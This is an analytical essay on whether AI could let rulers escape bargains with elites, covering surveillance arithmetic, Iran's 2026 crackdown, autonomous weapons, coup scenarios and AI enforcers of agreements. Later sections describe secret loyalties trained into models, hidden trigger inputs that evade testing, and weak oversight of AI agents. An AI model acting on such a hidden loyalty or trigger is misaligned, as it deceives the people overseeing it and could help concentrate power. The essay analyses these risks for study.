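In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no government will be able to use AI to pick out dangerous citizens reliably, however good the technology gets. Any such system needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must look before it flags them. If the threshold is high, the police miss real opponents, and if it is low, they harass many harmless people and make enemies of them.

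Their example is a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The police can investigate everyone it flags, which takes an enormous amount of work and angers thousands of loyal citizens, or they can ignore the alerts.

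This is a good argument about whole populations, but rulers have more reason to fear their own officers. If ten of a country's 300 most senior officers are plotting a coup, the same system will wrongly flag only about three of the other 290.

| Group scanned | Accuracy | Real threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens, 10 threats | 99% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
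| 300 officers, 10 plotters | 99% | 9.9 | 2.9 | 77% |
| 300 officers, 10 plotters | 90% | 9 | 29 | 24% |

A ruler's most trusted investigators could look into 13 officers a week. Even at 90 percent accuracy, they would have only 38 cases, or about three weeks' work. The shortage of investigators that protects ordinary citizens therefore gives very little protection to elites, who are most likely to remove a dictator.

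The table probably makes detecting coup plots look too easy. There are few past plots for a system to learn from, and senior officers know a lot about surveillance. False accusations also do more harm in a small group, because a loyal general who learns that he is under investigation may start plotting for the first time. The ruler must also trust whoever runs the system. The table's figures are only calculations so far, and the data on Chinese unrest can't test them because those data include no coups.

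Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. More computing power may make a system more accurate, and a 99.999 percent accurate system would flag only about ten innocent people in a million. The police could also run a second check on everyone the first one flags. If the second check were also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100.

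Their other two reasons are stronger. Once people know what the system looks for, they change their behaviour, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, reporting less trouble than there is when the central government demands calm and more when it demands vigilance.

China used health codes to control people's movements during the pandemic. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the episode to show how such systems lose public trust. It is also a familiar agency problem, because the central government had built the codes to fight disease and its subordinates used them to protect themselves.

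They do think AI helps rulers with some tasks, such as identifying a known suspect or filtering predictable kinds of content. After Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in the Moscow metro in 2019, the authorities used the metro's surveillance system to identify him. Identifying a man whose picture is already on file is much easier than predicting which of a million passengers will demonstrate next year.

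### New elites who depend on the ruler

AI could also weaken a ruler's established allies without surveillance, by giving him new ones. The political scientist José Kaire studies how autocrats respond to economic change. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, a July 2026 interview, he says that new sources of wealth can let a leader bring in new allies and so depend less on the old elites.

Kaire's main example is China. Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If this produces a group of rich people who owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support. Kaire adds that we don't yet know how far this goes.

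North and colleagues would call this a change in the dominant coalition. The new members would receive large rents but have no violence potential of their own, which would make them safer partners than generals. They couldn't replace the generals, though, because a software billionaire who can pay for a campaign or run a censorship system still has no troops to clear protesters from a square.

Rulers and the makers of surveillance technology may also depend on each other. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who needs a steady supply of the technology has a reason to respect its makers' property. If only two or three companies could supply it, the ruler might find their owners quite hard to discipline.

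In his wider research, Kaire found that about half of autocracies became more repressive after opening up their economies. He argues that leaders cracked down on the opposition partly to reassure powerful insiders who feared losing influence. A leader with weak insiders has less need to do this, so if AI weakened the old elites, it would also weaken one motive for repression. But the leader would also have fewer people around him who could stop him.

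### Iran in January 2026

Iran's government had invested heavily in surveillance before January 2026, when it faced its largest protests since 1979. After the protests of 2022, it installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking the code. The 2026 demonstrations, over the falling currency and rising food prices, spread to all 31 provinces, and many people began to demand the end of the Islamic Republic.

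According to The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance* (2026), the uprising came close to succeeding, and the government needed a crackdown far deadlier than the one in Tiananmen Square to stop it. The newspaper's sources included two former members of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that exists to protect the regime. Gooya News' *جمهوری اسلامی از آنچه تاکنون گزارش شده، به سقوط نزدیک‌تر بود* (2026) summarises their account in Persian. It says the government had long had a four-stage plan for suppressing protests, and its leaders ordered the highest stage, which gave the Guards more power and came with widespread cuts to communications.

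Events in Mashhad, one of Iran's largest cities, suggest how much depended on the security forces in the streets. Witnesses quoted in Gooya News' *شبی که مشهد «سقوط کرد»* (2026) describe unarmed crowds so large that in some places the forces couldn't enter them and shot from a distance or from rooftops. After midnight the forces pulled back from some streets, and some protesters believed they had freed the city. Then the forces returned and the shooting got worse. A spokesman for the interior ministry denied that Mashhad had fallen.

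Iran's security forces used heavy machine guns, snipers and gunmen on motorcycles, according to International Business Times' *The Iranian Regime Actually Got Close to Falling During January's Uprising* (2026). All of these required people willing to fire at a crowd. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime also used foreign Shia militias. Rulers have often preferred foreign troops for such work, presumably because they are less likely to have relatives among the protesters.

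Nobody knows how many people died. PRO TV Chișinău's *Cele 48 de ore în care soarta Iranului a atârnat de un* (2026) reports that the government put the toll at 3,117, while Human Rights Activists in Iran counted at least 7,068 deaths, including about 200 members of the armed forces and government bodies. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Iran seems to be evidence that AI surveillance can't replace violence. The cameras did not stop people from protesting, and the regime survived because enough armed men obeyed. But Iran is a weak test of how much surveillance can do, since China's is more extensive. We also can't tell how many smaller protests the cameras had discouraged in earlier years.

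It is harder to say why the Iranian forces fired when the Stasi had refused even to make arrests. The Guards own large businesses and could expect little mercy from a new government, so their γ in Dragu and Gieczewski's model would be high, but the Stasi's was high too. One difference is that East Germany's leaders had lost Soviet backing, so a crackdown looked much less likely to save them.

A ruler in Tehran had to rely on men who saved the regime but were not necessarily happy to serve it. *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026), by the journalist Roxana Saberi, quotes handwritten messages she exchanged with a riot police officer from Iran's Kurdish minority. In April, after weeks of American and Israeli air strikes had killed many of his colleagues, he wrote, "We are all broken," and said the officers were angry and afraid to stay at their posts. He is only one officer, and the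 strikes had a lot to do with his mood.

### How many people do autonomous weapons need?

Some weapons can already fire without a human command for each shot. The Phalanx gun, which has protected American warships since the 1980s, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a pilot has selected, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them.

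In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots. People still steered the machines remotely, and others had to plan the attack, load the weapons and repair the machines that came back. Removing the pilot from an aircraft doesn't always save labour. In 2011, the US Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Newer machines may need far fewer, and the number will probably keep falling.

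A ruler's position depends less on how many people his armed forces need than on how many of them could stop an operation by refusing. An officer who fires into a crowd knows what he is doing, but a mechanic who services a drone may not know where it will fly, and somebody else can take over if he resigns.

Even people who are supposed to check a machine's decisions may have little influence over them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for surveillance, policing and targeting, and finds that weak compliance by users can cancel out human oversight. The six include a Chinese police platform used in Xinjiang and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested. The Israeli military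 disputed the report and said that its analysts examine targets independently. If +972 is right, the officers were hardly in a position to refuse a target, although pilots still flew the aircraft that dropped the bombs.

Controlling a city also involves work that current weapons don't do, such as searching houses and guarding prisoners. In September 2026, Iran's police chief said his forces had arrested 6,000 people over the January protests (The Express Tribune, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026). Cameras may have helped identify some of them, but officers still had to make the arrests.

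## Would AI-controlled coercion end the bargain among elites?

If machines could search houses, make arrests and fire on crowds, a ruler could do without most of the people who now share his rents. Elites hold privileges because they or their allies can fight. If drones that obey only the president replaced a general's regiments, the general would have no troops to lead into a revolt or restrain from one.

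*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes how police and soldiers limit a government. If the government harms them or the communities they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse orders, as Stasi precincts did in 1989. A government with an automated security force would have less reason to fear overthrow or refusal.

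In the worked example, A and B collect 100 a year in peace, and the winner of a war collects 60. Suppose A acquires an army of machines and his chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The least B will accept rather than fight then falls from 30 a year to 3. B may still get more than that, because peace yields 40 a year more than war, and both men prefer any split that gives B between 3 and 43 to fighting.

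### A coalition of one

Machines also change how many partners a ruler wants. In the earlier example of a coalition sharing 100 a year equally, a lone ruler had a 10 percent chance of survival, so he did best with two partners. Suppose machines raise his chance of surviving alone to 80 percent.

| Members | Chance of survival, human forces | Expected rent per member | Chance of survival, machines | Expected rent per member |
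|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 23.3 | 0.95 | 31.7 |

The best coalition is now the ruler alone, and this result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If partners share rents equally, a ruler gains from taking on a partner only if this more than doubles his chance of survival, which is impossible when that chance is already above one half. So he does best alone as long as the machines give him a better than even chance of surviving.

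Equal sharing is a strong assumption, though, because a ruler with machines could offer a partner much less than half. One partner raises his chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9, so he gains as long as he pays that partner less than about 11 a year. He would pay at most about 16 in total for two partners, whereas with human forces he would have given up almost 86. Under these assumptions, the ruler would have a few well-paid helpers, whom he could dismiss without much risk to himself.

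### How one person could come to command the machines

The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They think such AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

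AI might openly obey a single leader. A president who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand that military robots follow his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a foreign rival leads a government to buy robots hurriedly and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current American law might allow the government to program robots simply to obey the president.

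AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to its successors, one of which might eventually control weapons.

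The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. They might use it to hack and take over other people's military machines, or to build their own force before anyone noticed. They might also use it for conventional politics, such as finding legal loopholes and planning campaigns, which would require no robots.

Coup plotters may not need to control most of a country's forces. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing a radio station. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing. Human soldiers might do nothing out of confusion or fear, and machines might do nothing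 because their designers, as a precaution, told them to stay out of any constitutional crisis. In that case, dividing the machines among many commanders would protect the other elites less than it seems to.

According to Forethought, the new ruler could replace even his loyal supporters with AI after such a coup. A colonel who understands this should doubt that he will get his promised reward once the ruler no longer needs him. He has good reason to refuse to help while his refusal still matters, although the plotters might not need him if they have secretly loyal AI or a hacked command system.

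The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate of about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This judgement is hard to check against history, because past plotters all needed soldiers, and nobody knows how many more people would have attempted a coup if they hadn't.

### Would another rival still appear?

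North and colleagues assume that a new violence specialist always emerges, so no victor is ever secure. AI could remove the most familiar source of new rivals, a victor's own officers. It wouldn't necessarily remove others, such as a provincial governor who buys drones, a company that makes them, or a hacker who takes control of them.

Cheap machines that let a ruler do without allies would also make a lone outsider more dangerous. In the model by van Besouw and colleagues, the parameter m measures how much a group's size matters in a conflict. Cheap machines should lower m, since one person can then command a force that used to take thousands. Suppose there are 99 elite members and one warlord, and the elite's fighting advantage θ is 2. The warlord controls about 5 percent of production if m is 0.5, and about 24 percent if m falls to 0.1.

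The outsider becomes weak again only if the elite's advantage also grows. If θ rises to 20 while m stays at 0.1, the warlord's share falls to about 3 percent. So AI would undermine the assumption about rivals if one side had much better machines than everyone else, and might strengthen it if capable machines were easy to get.

Davidson and his co-authors give several reasons to expect a large gap. The cost of developing the best AI keeps rising, governments may merge competing projects for security reasons, and AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a big one. These concerns are reasonable, but a company can be far ahead in AI without having more drones than an army, and a large number of ordinary drones might still threaten a palace.

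If no new rival could emerge, victory would be worth 100 a year instead of 60. With a 0.95 chance of winning, A would then leave B at most about 5 a year, plus whatever A would pay to avoid the fighting.

### The danger before the machines are ready

B can see this coming and may attack while he still has a chance. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A's machines will raise his chance of winning to 0.95 next year. A war does lasting damage, so the winner collects 60 a year from then on. Both men value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so an income of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 10 today.

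If B fights now, he has an even chance of 60 a year, which is worth 0.5 × 60 × 10 = 300. Even if A offers him the whole 100 this year to keep the peace, B can insist on only 3 a year from next year, which is worth 0.9 × 3 × 10 = 27 today. Peace is therefore worth 127 to B, so he fights.

A would gladly promise more, since war would badly hurt him too, but both men know the promise will be worthless once power has shifted. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between rising and declining states.

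Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, building on the political scientist James Fearon's work, shows that large and rapid shifts in power can explain several apparently different kinds of war. In Powell's general condition, the most that A can credibly offer is everything this year, plus whatever future income remains after A has taken the least he would accept. With the numbers above, B is sure to fight if

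value to B of fighting now > 100 + 0.9 × (1,000 − value to A of fighting next year)

The 1,000 is the value of all future income in peace. Fighting next year would be worth 0.95 × 60 × 10 = 570 to A, so the right-hand side is 487. This is more than 300, so war isn't certain after all under Powell's condition.

The two results depend on who gets the 40 a year that peace saves. The result is 127 if A takes all of it once he is stronger, and 487 if B does. Peace is worthwhile for B only if he expects at least about 22 a year after the shift. An even split of the savings would give him 23, which is just enough.

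War becomes harder to avoid if it destroys less:

| Yearly income left to the winner | Value to B of fighting now | Value of peace to B if A later takes all the savings | Value of peace to B if B later keeps all the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 127 | 487 |
| 90 | 450 | 140.5 | 230.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 145 | 145 |

If the winner would keep more than about 74 a year, B fights even if he expects to receive all the savings from peace. AI could raise the amount the winner keeps in two ways. A quick seizure of power by precise machines may do less damage than a civil war, and a victor who expects no new rivals can keep more of what he has won. The conditions that would let A rule alone therefore also give B the strongest reason to attack first.

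A slower shift is less dangerous. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year, taking nine years to go from 0.5 to 0.95. Even if A drives the hardest possible bargain, he can keep the peace by paying B 57 in the first year, 54 in the second, and so on down to 33 in the ninth, then 3 a year after that. B never does better by fighting, yet he ends up with almost nothing. If A bargained just as hard but his chance of winning rose from 0.5 to more than about 0.63 in a single year, B would fight.

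Elites may also bargain over the sources of their power. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory that a state gives up makes it weaker in the next negotiation. The state never fights if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can break down when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. A general might let the president replace his regiments one at a time but refuse to hand over the software that controls all the new drones, because that would transfer the drones' power in a single step.

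Surprise attacks create a similar problem. In Powell's analysis, no peace between two patient sides is stable if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by too much. The limit is about 67 percentage points if a war would destroy 40 percent of the income, and about 11 points if it would destroy only 10 percent. Hacking could plausibly create an advantage of that size, since the side that moves first might disable much of the other's force before it could respond.

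A can partly choose how fast to move. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) studies governments that face an armed opposition and must decide whether to disarm it, and how quickly. The calculation above suggests that A should move slowly, or so secretly that B notices too late. AI may be easier to hide than regiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues 2026) notes that AI companies choose whether to report how far they have automated their own research, and that each uses its own measures. But B may know that A could be hiding something, and attack even if no secret program exists.

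Elites who feel threatened can attempt a coup instead of going to war. According to an essay in Fortune (2026), an autocrat who opens up the economy risks a coup if powerful insiders feel threatened by the new business class. A leader who announced a robot army would presumably alarm insiders more.

They could also try to control the technology themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that in a cynical world, leaders who feared a coup would put their allies in charge of AI companies. If several factions did this, the result might closely resemble the old practice of dividing ministries among factions.

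### Suppliers and engineers

A ruler who relied on AI-controlled force would still need people to keep the machines working. Drones and robots need chips, electricity, software and repairs. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that control over AI infrastructure depends on this whole system, including its networks and service providers, not just on owning the chips.

Suppose that the ruler gets his machines from one supplier, and that his probability of survival is 0.8 with them and 0.1 without them, as before. He would rather pay the supplier up to 87 of his 100 a year than do without the machines. A single indispensable supplier could therefore take most of the rents, which would make it a second member of the ruler's coalition. If three companies sold machines of the same quality, competition would drive the price down towards the cost of making them. A supplier's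 share depends on how hard it is to replace, much as a lord's share depended on how many men he could bring.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier paper from Apollo Research, which also published the handoff report, describes how a company might gain this kind of power without planning to. A government that came to rely on advanced AI for critical strategic operations would find it hard to refuse the company that supplied it.

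How quickly a supplier can restrain the ruler also matters. A chip manufacturer can weaken a robot army over several years by refusing to sell replacements, but it can't stop an attack planned for tomorrow. A company that runs the army's software remotely might be able to stop the attack within minutes. A ruler would try to reduce both kinds of dependence by stockpiling parts and insisting on software that runs without the company's help.

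He could also arrest the company's owners if they live in his country, but foreign suppliers are harder to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries so that power doesn't become too concentrated. A ruler who depended on imports would then have to keep foreign companies and governments content, even though they were not part of his coalition.

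Engineers look like weaker candidates for a new elite, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do much of the work that a staff strike at an AI company would once have stopped. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 90 percent of the code the company adopts. AI led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, research agents do 5.7 days of work for every day worked by a person.

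People at these companies still choose the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues say that the companies expect to be able to hand the whole process over to AI systems between 2027 and 2028. If they do, ordinary engineers will have little bargaining power from threatening to withhold their work, and the few people who control access to the systems will have a great deal. This evidence concerns research and software. Mechanics who repair drones may keep their bargaining power for longer than the programmers who wrote the drones' code. But mechanics are easier to replace than regiments with their own commanders, and they would need to organise before they could demand a share of the rents.

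### Whom do the machines obey?

A ruler who wants to rule alone has to be sure that the machines will obey him and not the people who built them. He has some experience of judging generals, but the ways he can control them, such as watching whom they meet, promoting their rivals and holding their families hostage, don't work on software.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that auditors who examine only a model's answers may miss them. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from a robot joining a coup, but it makes the worry less hypothetical.

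A careful buyer may also be able to detect a secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that only a limited number of people are likely to be the hidden master, perhaps 25 of whom deserve close attention, so investigators can test a model for loyalty to each of them. Whoever plants the loyalty will probably have to instruct an AI researcher in ordinary language, which can leave a record, and must also make sure later training doesn't remove the loyalty. A loyalty planted at one company is probably absent from its competitors' models, so the buyer can use those models to check the suspect one.

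The last of these safeguards requires competitors of similar ability. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, and a weaker model might then miss what a stronger one was hiding. A ruler would want several suppliers because they keep each other's prices down and their systems can check each other, but he may not be able to find them. If he buys the best weapons from the only company that can make them, he has to trust what that company tells him about whom they obey.

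The machines might also pursue goals that nobody intended. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models researchers had trained to misbehave. They also estimate that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside the companies, and that other AI systems do most of the checking. A ruler could discover during a crisis that his force obeyed neither him nor any rival.

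A cautious ruler might therefore keep some human soldiers who could switch off or destroy the machines, as Bashir kept the RSF as a counterweight to Sudan's army. Their commander could then withhold this protection, so the ruler would have to pay him for it.

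## Could AI make the bargain among elites permanent?

A ruler can do without his partners only if he alone controls the machines. Suppose the president commands the army's drones, the navy runs its own, and a private company operates a third force. None of the three can safely rob the others, so they still have to share the rents and keep the peace. The bargain survives, but with fewer members, because nobody has to pay a general who no longer has troops, or the cement importer he used to protect.

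### How many holders would be left?

The number of holders depends partly on how much a war would destroy. Suppose that three equally strong holders share 100 a year, about 33 each, and that any two of them are sure to defeat the third. If a war would leave only 60 a year, the two victors would get 30 each, so they do better by leaving the third alone. If a war fought with precise machines would leave 90, the victors would get 45 each, so they have a reason to get rid of the third. Two holders gain by doing this whenever a war would leave more than about 67 a year.

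A and B might not then fight each other. If a second war also destroyed a tenth of the income, each could expect about 40 a year from fighting, compared with 45 from peace. Low-damage warfare could therefore shrink the coalition to two members but no further, provided that neither captures C's machines and becomes stronger than the other.

Some of the holders could be companies. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which robotics companies have fleets that can mine, manufacture and defend themselves. Such a company would be a violence specialist in North and colleagues' sense. Its employees look to it for protection and become more loyal to it than to their country, much as people in a natural state attach themselves to a patron. The scenario ends in a war between companies and governments, but it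 isn't evidence of how likely these events are.

### A promise that B could rely on

Suppose again that A and B are evenly matched this year, but A's machines will raise his chance of winning to 0.95 next year. This can make B attack now. B expects 300 from fighting, so he would accept a permanent 30 a year instead, which is also worth 300 at the same discount factor of 0.9. A would keep 70 a year, worth 700, whereas he expects 300 from war. If A paid slightly more than 30, both would be better off than if they fought.

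But next year A could break the deal without attacking B. He could pay B 3 instead of 30, and B would have to accept it, because 3 is all he could expect from a war he would almost certainly lose. A gains 27 a year by breaking his promise, so B can trust him only if A would lose more than that by doing so.

| Yearly income left to the winner of a war | What B needs now | What B would settle for next year | A's yearly gain from breaking his promise |
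|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 90 | 45 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The less a war destroys, the more A has to promise and the more he gains by cheating.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) offers an early suggestion for how to bind A. It assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Rivals who disagree but are willing to compromise could then jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold the compromise, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The paper calls this idea speculative and spends only a few sentences on it.

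An AI enforcer would be a large change to North and colleagues' theory. Their dominant coalition has to be an adherent organisation, held together by its members' own interest in cooperating, because no third party can enforce agreements among them. An AI enforcer would be that third party, so the coalition would become a contractual organisation, whose members can rely on outside enforcement.

The elites' own drones could enforce the bargain without a separate army. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two players who would otherwise cheat each other can cooperate if they act through programs that read each other's code. Each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so neither gains by submitting anything else. A and B could similarly put the same rules into all of their drones, so that A's own drones would reject orders to threaten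 B. But B would have to check that A's drones run the code he has read, and that A isn't building different ones elsewhere.

They would also have to act soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The example supports this. A has a good reason to sign this year because B can still fight, but by next year A can take 97 a year without signing anything.

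### Deaths, plots and misjudged strength

In the data that Cox and colleagues collected, the median regime lasted eight years, which corresponds to about an 8 percent chance of ending in any given year. If AI removed three-quarters of that risk, the median would rise to about 33 years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to remove more than 99 percent of the risk, bringing it below 0.07 percent a year. These figures assume a constant risk, although regimes that have already lasted a long time fail less often. Elites may also keep their bargain when a regime falls. Still, AI could make bargains last much longer without making them close to permanent.

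One reason bargains among elites fail is that leaders die, and their successors may want different terms. It is unclear how much this matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power before they die, but the deaths of those still in office may allow large changes.

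An AI enforcer doesn't age, and its owners can keep copies in many places, so an assassin can't kill it. It could hold A's heir to A's promises and settle in advance who inherits B's share. Armies and companies also outlive their leaders, but a new leader may think the old deal was a mistake.

AI could also expose plots among a ruler's officers, or replace the officers altogether. But Finnveden and colleagues note that coups sometimes preserve stability by stopping leaders from making changes. Generals who expected to lose from a war might have stopped A from breaking his agreement with B, but the machines that replace them may simply obey him.

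The third problem is that rivals misjudge each other's strength. A and B can't agree if each thinks he has a 90 percent chance of winning. In principle, they could give the same AI system full information about both forces and accept its estimate, but revealing a strength can destroy it. If A's best weapon is a flaw in B's software, A can't prove that he has it without helping B to repair the flaw. An AI inspector might solve this if it examined both sides' secrets, reported a single number, and was then reset to its earlier state, with no memory of what it saw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AI systems in this way for a different purpose, to keep their goals from changing.

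The closest thing so far is an inspection by people. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, saw internal information about how fast the company is progressing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. This suggests an inspector can report on a rival's strength without giving away its secrets, although readers then have to trust the inspector.

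Their estimate was also rough. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 employees, but its estimate of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. If an inspector gave A and B a range that wide for their relative strength, each could believe the figure that favoured him.

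### Who writes the enforcer?

A and B would each like to write the enforcer's code in their own favour. Suppose A's engineers write it because they are better at it. They could hide an instruction to ignore B's complaints, triggered by something that only they know. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system might misbehave only when it receives the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which testers can't calculate and so can't include in a test. They suggest supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or examining its internal computations directly, which would require much better tools than researchers have now.

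A and B could each build an enforcer instead. But if punishment requires both enforcers to agree, A's enforcer can block any punishment of A, and if one is enough, B's enforcer can punish A without cause. A third enforcer could break the tie, as long as A and B can find a builder neither of them can bribe or threaten.

The enforcer also has to interpret the agreement as the world changes. Suppose the agreement gives B 30 percent of customs revenue, and ten years later robots make nearly everything at home, so there are hardly any imports to tax. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the parties store AI judges that have learned in detail what the agreement means, including in unusual cases. When a dispute arises, the parties start up several fresh copies, describe the situation to each in a different way, and compare the answers. This protects well against a judge whose views have drifted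 over the years. It helps less if A and B never agreed on what should happen without customs revenue, which is quite likely.

Finnveden and colleagues think people would need to solve only a relatively simple version of the problem of making AI pursue its intended goals. One reason is that an institution that already dominates the world can ban competing systems, so its own can be slow and inefficient as long as they are reliable. A and B can't ban competing systems at the start. Their enforcer has to restrain A's best machines from the first year, so it can't be much less capable than they are. An enforcer that strong would also be worth seizing, because anyone who took control of it, perhaps through a routine security update, could rule both A and B.

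Automatic punishment has its own dangers. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments program red lines into their drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. One fleet slightly crosses a line, the other overreacts and crosses a further line, and the exchange grows into a world war. The governments' leaders struggle to stop it, partly because backing down looks weak.

If A can talk the enforcer out of punishing him, it doesn't bind him, but if nobody can, it will also punish mistakes. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of starting a war by mistake, it would have about a 40 percent chance of starting at least one within fifty years. Smaller penalties, such as temporarily cutting off the electricity to A's drone factories, would do less harm when imposed by mistake. In the example, they would be enough if they cost A more than 27 a year.

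### When strength changes faster than the agreement

In the theory, a bargain lasts while each member's share roughly matches his strength. An enforcer that keeps paying B 30 a year while his strength falls deliberately maintains a mismatch, and A will look for a way out as long as the mismatch lasts. If A's machines improve every year, the enforcer has to improve too.

The pace of AI research makes this harder. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes around 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

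Suppose that A and B start level and A then advances twice as fast. After twelve months, A is ahead by a full year of B's progress. If A advances 1.1 times as fast, his lead is about five weeks, and if he advances 2.9 times as fast, it is nearly two years. An agreement written for a one-year lead might not hold if the lead were nearly two years.

But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and A's lead would be much smaller if B were speeding up too. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so we don't know how well the estimate applies to something as messy as a military campaign.

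Elites would also have less time to renegotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast, while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The paper recommends building AI tools for making deals. These might help A and B keep up, but A and B would still have to decide whether to accept the proposed deals.

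A and B could agree to reduce B's share gradually as A's machines improve, but B would end up with very little, as he does when power shifts slowly. Or they could tell the enforcer to stop both of them from developing new weapons. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which an institution halts all technological progress so that it never faces a situation its founders didn't foresee.

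A freeze would probably preserve the balance between A and B for a while, but it would leave them exposed to a foreign state that didn't freeze. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention among the main reasons why past governments fell. Foreign armies, for example, ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. When Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution could last for millions of years, they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. Two factions in one country can't arrange that by themselves.

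Finnveden and colleagues also think people could build up stability gradually, starting with arrangements meant to last a few decades. That would be easier to agree on, and A and B could learn from their mistakes. But each time they extended the arrangement, A would be in a stronger position to demand new terms.

### New armed groups

Even a perfectly enforced agreement between A and B wouldn't bind C, who never signed it. North and colleagues assume a new violence specialist always arises, and open-weight models could make it easier to become one, because anyone can download them.

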